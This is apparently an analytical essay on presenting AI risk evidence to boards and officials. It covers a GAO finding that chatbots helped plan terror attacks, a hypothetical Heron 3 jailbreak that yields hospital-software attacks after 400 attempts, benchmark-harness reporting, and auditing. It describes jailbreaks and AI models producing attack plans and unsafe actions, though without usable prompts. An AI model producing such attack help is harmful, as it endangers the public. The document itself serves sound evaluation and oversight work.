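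OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and, according to FedScoop, said that three fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was under 1%, but someone who kept asking could still get such a response. OpenAI also reported that in its own check, its newer GPT-6 Astra refused the requests behind those three responses.

GAO also checked the quality of the information. Investigators consulted experts, visited sites and judged the plans "largely viable". IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) lists errors, including inaccurate maps, physical barriers that a platform overlooked, and an attack date that didn't match the scheduled event. Investigators had assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so OpenAI asked which details had come from ChatGPT.

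The study's most important omission was a baseline. GAO acknowledged that the details weren't new and that many were available online. It wrote that AI had completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That may be right, but the study didn't test it, because no second team did the same work with only a search engine. When Anthropic pointed this out, GAO answered that a controlled comparison would be useful, but that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

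Hassan was therefore justified in saying that the threat is no longer theoretical, if she meant that people can get this kind of help from ordinary products. GAO's results are a good reason to hold a hearing and pay for the missing comparison, but they aren't enough to predict when an attack will happen. A law requiring particular safeguards would need further evidence about which ones work.

GAO withheld its prompts so that nobody could copy them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking its work. Anthropic asked for more detail to reproduce the results and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Giving the prompts privately to the developers and one independent laboratory would keep them mostly secret and let someone check the work.

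Lawmakers had already seen another kind of demonstration at an April briefing, where researchers let them try "uncensored" models, which have no built-in safeguards (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Such a session can show what a model can do, but not whether the safeguards on ordinary products work. A member who attended and later read about the GAO study could easily confuse the two.

### Why the story stays in memory

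In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann studied how well people remember stories and statistics. Participants estimated how many of a product's reviews were positive. For some products they received a statistic that summarized many reviews, and for others they read a story, which was a single review with some detail. They gave estimates immediately and a day later. Over that day, the effect of the statistics on their estimates faded by 73%, while the effect of the stories faded by 32%.

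Suppose a test result and a demonstration each move a minister's estimate of a risk by 10 points on Monday. If her memory works like the participants', by Tuesday the test result still moves her estimate by about 3 points and the demonstration by about 7. Even if she weighed the two sensibly in the briefing, she may base a decision on Tuesday mostly on the demonstration.

People also recalled a story better when the question resembled its content. A minister deciding about hospital security will probably remember the video about hospital software before she remembers a table of refusal rates. The comparison is limited because the participants were judging products rather than national security, and an official usually has notes and advisers to remind her. A jailbreak can also prove something by itself, unlike a single product review.

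*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling et al., 2020), which combined 61 papers, found that stories influenced people more than statistics when the subject involved a severe threat, people's health or the reader personally, while statistics had more influence when people were not emotionally involved. A demonstration of a bomb plot or a hospital attack closely matches the conditions that favor stories, so analysts should expect it to have more influence than their tables.

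The analyst can include the numbers in the story. "She tried 400 times over two weeks before it worked" is probably easier to remember than a failure rate of 0.25%, although these studies didn't test that wording. The written record of the decision should include the same sentence, since the minister may reread the record months later.

### Presenting a demonstration fairly

Before showing anyone the video, the analysts should check whether it is genuine, which version of the model it shows, and whether the usual safeguards were on. They can then work through five questions. The table continues the hypothetical Heron 3 case.

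| Question | How to answer it | Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How many attempts did it take? | Ask the finder about failures too, then rerun the working prompt | 400 attempts to find it. It then worked in 14 of 20 reruns |
| What could people already do? | Give the same task to other models, and to a skilled person without AI, with no hints about where the flaw is | Three public models failed. A security expert needed nine days |
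| How broad is it? | Try the technique on other targets and other kinds of attack | It worked on 2 of 12 other hospital programs and for none of 10 other kinds of attack |
| How bad could it be? | Ask someone who runs the target system what an attacker could do next | An attacker could shut down bookings for days but could not reach patient records |
| What remains unknown? | List what nobody has tested, and when an answer is due | Whether someone could extend the technique, and whether anyone else has it |

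If the finder won't disclose how many attempts failed, the analysts should write "unknown" rather than guess. They also shouldn't wait for every answer before acting. Rerunning the prompt and trying it on a few other models may take an afternoon, while an expert comparison could take weeks. In the meantime, the company can take an easily reversed precaution, such as blocking requests about hospital software.

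The analysts could then tell the board:

> "A researcher got Heron 3 to write a working attack on hospital booking software. It took her 400 attempts, but the prompt she found now works about two times in three. Other public models we tried can't do this, and an expert would need about nine days. The prompt also works on a few similar programs, but we haven't got it to work for any other kind of attack. A hospital could lose its bookings for several days. We don't know whether anyone else has the prompt. We have blocked requests of this kind and will report again on Friday."

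The board should see this statement before the video, so the directors know about the 400 attempts when they watch the one that worked. The same questions apply when a company uses a demonstration to reassure people. If an executive types a dangerous request in front of a minister and the model refuses, this shows only that the model refused once, and even a poor filter would usually pass that test.

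## Keeping persuasion honest and checking that the message was understood

An executive who shows a minister one refusal and a researcher who sends a board her most alarming video are both trying to persuade. Analysts disagree about whether they should try to persuade anyone. Some think they should set out the evidence and leave the conclusion to the decision-maker, while others think the people who know the evidence best should make a recommendation.

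### The case for only informing

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) summarizes and tests five rules for communicating evidence that Michael Blastland and colleagues proposed. The first is that communicators should aim to inform and not persuade. They should also present benefits and risks without making weak evidence look equal to strong, disclose uncertainties, state how good the evidence is, and correct misunderstandings that are already circulating. The first rule matters because a message written to persuade tends to leave out whatever weakens it, so readers can't weigh the evidence themselves. It also matters because an analyst has usually measured only the risks of a release, while the board has to consider its benefits too.

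In one of the experiments, 1,034 British adults read about a proposed nuclear power plant. Half read a persuasive text based on government documents that argued for the plant, and the others read a balanced version rewritten under the five rules. On a seven-point scale of trustworthiness, readers rated the balanced text 4.92 and the persuasive text 4.70. A similar experiment with vaccine messages found no significant difference on average. In both experiments, people who started out neutral or skeptical trusted the balanced text more.

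These effects are small and were found in members of the public, but an analyst most needs the trust of the director who disagrees with her. In the vaccine experiment, the 14% of people with the most favorable opinions found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. A chief executive who already wants to launch may likewise prefer a memo that argues only for launching.

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles an expert can play. A science arbiter answers questions that evidence can settle, such as whether Heron 3's safeguards stopped 95% of test attempts. An honest broker sets out what the board could do, and may add an option nobody had considered, such as release to checked customers only. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows people possible destinations without telling them which to choose.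 An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. A pure scientist stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that such people exist.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as a scientific finding. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, he accuses the IPCC of doing this by slipping assumptions into its analysis. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it is easy to hide a preference this way. In the hypothetical risk model for cyberattacks, an analyst who wanted to delay release could assume 400 attempts a year by newcomers instead of 100. The estimated added harm from release would rise from $14 million to $32 million a year, without her having to argue for a delay.

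### The case for recommending

If the analysts bring only a list of options to a release meeting, the board will still hear a recommendation, because the head of product will arrive with a launch date and reasons to keep it. The board may then side with whoever argues hardest. If it hears no objection from its safety team, it will also probably assume that the team has none.

A recommendation is also easier to check later than a list of options. Advice to "wait until the retest" can turn out to be right or wrong, but an analyst who listed three options with their advantages can claim to have foreseen whatever happened.

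An analyst cannot inform people without influencing them, because she decides which options to list and which result to put first. Pielke himself thinks it is very difficult for one person to act as an honest broker on a political issue, and prefers committees. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* also notes that honest brokers are more often organizations than people. Members of a safety team who disagree can check one another's choices, but a small company's only analyst has nobody to check hers.

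The two positions are compatible in practice. Kerr and colleagues compared a one-sided message with a balanced message that recommended nothing. They note that a message could combine all the balanced information with an open recommendation, but they did not test one. Their results therefore support including the evidence against a recommendation, but don't justify leaving the recommendation out.

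### An analyst who thinks the release is unsafe

Suppose Heron 3 has just reached the 95% target in its retest. The plan now allows release, but one analyst believes the target was too low, because criminals can keep trying until something works.

Pielke contrasts an expert's role when a tornado is approaching with the expert's role in setting abortion policy. Nearly everyone in the path of a tornado wants the same thing, so the expert can tell them to take shelter. On abortion, people who accept the same facts still disagree. When Heron 3 stopped only 80% of attempts, the analyst's position was like the tornado expert's. The board had already agreed on 95%, so she only had to report that the model fell short. Now she objects to the standard itself, and directors could accept every fact she gives them and still think the risk worth taking.

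If she followed the rule to inform only, she would list the options and keep her opinion to herself. The board would then not learn that someone who ran the tests wouldn't release the model, which is useful information. She could instead tell them:

> "The safeguards met your target. I would still wait, because someone who makes 50 attempts will probably get through at least once. The best argument against waiting is that we ban accounts after a few blocked requests, but I don't know how easily criminals can open new ones. We could find out in two weeks. How much risk to accept is your decision."

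A small exaggeration, such as leaving out the account bans or quoting only the top of each range, might prevent real attacks if she is right about the danger. But she could be wrong, and she hasn't measured what people would lose while they wait. If her colleagues expose the exaggeration, the board will discount her next warning. The launch team could also use the same reasoning to justify exaggerating the benefits. If she argues openly and loses, she can still add pressure without changing the evidence by putting her dissent on the record, taking it to the board's safety committee or refusing to sign the report.

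### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

An analyst can also mislead a board using only correct figures. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The same day, the foundation that built the benchmark published two correct scores for the model, 99.9% and 62.7%.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on both finishing and the number of moves taken. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two results come from different harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's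 hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Each of the two famous scores is the best of six settings, so they also differ in effort. With the adapter, choosing the best score hardly matters, since all six are between 96.7% and 99.9%. In the Standard harness, the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, so quoting only the best one gives a flattering picture there too.

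According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness allows a like-for-like comparison between companies' models, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that the model was artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals while the real world is more complex.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the result as evidence that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Its table compares Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra's harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that the changes do not specifically target this benchmark.

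The comparison with Sol is the misleading part. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. Astra's score is then about eight times Sol's, which is still a large improvement, but less than the thirteen times that the launch table suggests. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair without a caveat, so even specialist journalists can miss a footnote.

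OpenAI has a reasonable defense of the higher score. Any developer can use the adapter's features, so a customer may well get something closer to the 99.9% model than to the 62.7% one. On a test of a dangerous ability, the higher score would also be the more important one, because a capable attacker would use the best software available. A safety committee that saw only the Standard result would underestimate the model. An analyst could give an official both:

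> "Astra scored 63% under the conditions every model gets, up from 8% for OpenAI's previous model. With OpenAI's own memory software it scored nearly 100%. The test consists of puzzle games with fixed rules, so it doesn't measure how Astra would do on open-ended work."

Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, managed to fit most of this into a headline.

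### Other ways a true number misleads

A score can also lack a baseline. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, noted at the launch that Claude Fable 5, Astra's obvious rival, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether Astra's 99.9% put OpenAI ahead of Fable 5. The Opus 5 figure was also a weak guide, since Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, according to TNW.

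Relative changes can make a small difference sound large. OpenAI tested how often models did something unsafe while operating a computer. The rate was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra, a reduction of 89%. With an automatic reviewer that OpenAI normally provides, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%, a reduction of 58%, or 2.5 fewer incidents in 100 tasks. Customers who use the reviewer need the second comparison, and developers who run the model without it need the first. None of these rates describes ordinary use, because the tasks were unusually difficult and chosen to provoke mistakes.

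Leaving out absolute figures may also reduce trust. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about vaccines. About a third reported that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more skeptical, and nearly all of those blamed messages they couldn't understand. Most also thought key information was missing, including how large the effects were. People aren't always right about why they hold an opinion, so this is suggestive at best. An absolute difference can also mislead when given alone. A rise in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% sounds trivial as "1.2 points" and alarming as "five times", so the analyst should give both levels.

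A chart's scale can also mislead readers. Astra scored 60.3% on a life-science benchmark where Sol scored 59.9%. If a chart's axis started at 59.5%, Astra's bar would be twice as tall as Sol's. The scale of a benchmark can also change. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, introduced a harder version of its index soon after the launch, so a lower score on the new version would not mean a model had got worse.

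Figures sometimes change after people have started using them. A Fortune investigation, reported by TNW, found five altered metrics in OpenAI's launch post. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's score on a test with recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which cut Astra's apparent advantage from about seven times to a little over three. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the AI company Snorkel AI thought such changes were routine just before a launch, but suggested companies explain what they had changed. A board also needs changes explained, because a director who remembers 2% may not notice that the page now shows 4.2%.

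### Pressure from those who control publication

An honest report does the public little good if someone prevents its release. The U.S. government's main tester of AI models is a small Commerce Department unit, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources who said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the unit in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the president's new executive order. The unit continued to test models for the government.

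Officials can have good reasons to withhold details, since a description of how a model broke into a browser could help attackers. Security is a less convincing reason to withhold every conclusion. The unit was still not publishing in November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two anonymous former government officials who said that officials at the unit had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the administration might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The article gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one while the unit publishes nothing.

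Others argue that closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The unit gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and the White House had left it out of the AI threats section of a national security memo. Testers can't prevent much harm if nobody consults them. Private advice can also be franker, as RAND's advice to the Air Force was.

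But the unit could become more prominent while its findings became less candid. In April the White House forced out a new director within days of his arrival, so the staff have reason to soften bad news before anyone asks them to. Congress could test the argument by asking for examples of unwelcome results that reached the White House and what officials did about them. The unit could also report privately first and publish its conclusions after a fixed delay. Officials could remove dangerous technical details but not rewrite the conclusions, and they would have to disclose any removals.

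The executive order creates a similar problem in a different agency. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for the most capable hacking models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide. These centers don't take developers' money but do depend on federal contracts, so they would be better protected from company pressure than from political pressure.

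### What independent auditing could correct

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify developers' safety claims using confidential information. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, so they may gain if auditing grows.

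| Problem | What an auditor could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A company reports its best test set-up | Examine all the runs and repeat the test under standard conditions | Someone has to decide which set-up fits the decision |
| A company leaves out a bad result | Compare the report with internal records | The company may never have run the most worrying test |
| A company breaks its own safety policy | Check the release records against the policy | The policy may accept too much risk |
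| A director misreads a correct figure | Write clearer conclusions | Nobody knows whether she understood them |

An auditor also needs to see how a model reached its answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted by the Associated Press, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the flight was booked would record a success, even if the agent made a serious mistake along the way.

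Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make a correct audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. An auditor might write, "This applies to the version of 2 April, with both filters on."

The company's power over the auditor is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. The external auditors that the White House accord calls for by 31 December will work for the companies that hire them, as embedded evaluators partly do already. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and requiring waiting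 periods before people move between auditing and industry. A company's board could adopt the first two without waiting for a law.

### Checking what readers understood

A director can misread even an audited figure. Asking "Is that clear?" is a poor check, because people who have misunderstood something usually don't know it. Doctors and nurses instead ask patients to explain the instructions in their own words, a practice called teach-back. An analyst can do the same without making it sound like an exam by saying, "I want to check that I explained this properly. What would you tell a colleague who missed the meeting?"

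Three directors who read the original Heron 3 summary might answer like this.

| What the director says | What she misunderstood | How to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| "It stops 80% of criminals." | The figure is a share of attempts, and one criminal can make many | "It stopped 240 of 300 test attempts. A criminal can try again." |
| "It can't find new flaws." | The experts failed to see it happen, and had only three days | "We don't yet know whether it can find new flaws." |
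| "We'd cause seven attacks a year." | About four would happen anyway | "We expect about seven attacks a year instead of four." |

The analyst should also ask a question that the page doesn't answer directly, such as "What happens if the retest comes back at 93%?" A director has to understand how the target works to answer this, whereas she could repeat a sentence without understanding it.

Analysts can catch many of these mistakes earlier by giving the draft to colleagues in finance or legal who know nothing about the tests. Five readers are enough to reveal common problems. If one reader in three would misread a sentence, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will, but the chance falls to 41% if only one reader in ten would. Each new draft needs new readers, because people who saw the last one already know what it is supposed to mean. If the results are secret, the analysts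 can test the page with invented figures.

Understanding and persuasion need to be measured separately. In the nuclear power experiment, the persuasive text won more support for the plant even though readers trusted the text less. Kerr and colleagues asked readers only to rate their own comprehension, so the experiment can't show which text people understood better. A company that tests drafts should ask readers both to explain the finding and to say what they would do.

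| Hypothetical result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who would wait | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Readers who explained the finding correctly | 15 of 40 | 33 of 40 |

An analyst who counted only votes would choose version A, although most of its readers got the finding wrong. A single director's vote can also rest on a misunderstanding. If she votes to wait because she thinks the release would cause seven extra attacks, she may change her vote when she learns it is three. But once she can explain the finding correctly, the analysts have done their job of communicating it, and if she then votes to release, repeating the evidence more forcefully won't help.

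### Keeping a log and scoring the forecasts

The company can record what the director said in her own words, along with the decision, the reason for it and the version of the page she read. If an attack happens a year later, this record helps reviewers tell whether the analysts were wrong, she misunderstood them, or she understood and took a reasonable risk. The usual review of overrides can't distinguish these cases from the vote alone. The record should also include the analysts' dated forecasts, because people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

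The Brier score, which Friedman and colleagues used to grade officials' estimates, turns those forecasts into a track record:

*Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²*

As in that study, outcomes count as 1 or 0 and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, two analysts made four forecasts before Heron 3's release. Squared errors are in brackets.

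| Forecast | What happened | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a working jailbreak within a month | Yes | 70% (0.09) | 20% (0.64) |
| The safeguards still stop 95% of attempts in June | Yes | 80% (0.04) | 95% (0.0025) |
| A free model can write the same attacks by September | No | 30% (0.09) | 10% (0.01) |
| Police confirm a crime that used Heron 3 by September | No | 10% (0.01) | 5% (0.0025) |
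| **Brier score** | | **0.06** | **0.16** |

Analyst B was closer on three of the four questions but has the worse score, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If nobody had found a jailbreak that month, A would have scored 0.16 and B 0.01. One event reverses the ranking, so the board shouldn't choose between the two analysts based on four forecasts. It could still ask B why she thought a jailbreak was so unlikely.

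A useful warning can also lower a forecaster's score. If engineers read A's 70% forecast and fix the weakness, no jailbreak appears and A looks wrong. Analysts can avoid this by stating the condition in the forecast, as in "70% if we release with the current filter", and scoring it only if the company releases with that filter.

The Brier score is least informative for rare disasters, which are the events officials worry about most. Suppose the true yearly risk of an epidemic is 1.5%, and one expert says 1.5% while another says 0.3%. Their average scores would differ by only about 0.0001, and it would take well over a thousand such forecasts to tell reliably who was better. The company can instead score forecasts of more frequent events on the way to a disaster, such as how soon someone gets past a new filter. If an analyst does well on those, there is some reason to trust her estimate of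 the rare event, although nobody has checked that estimate itself.
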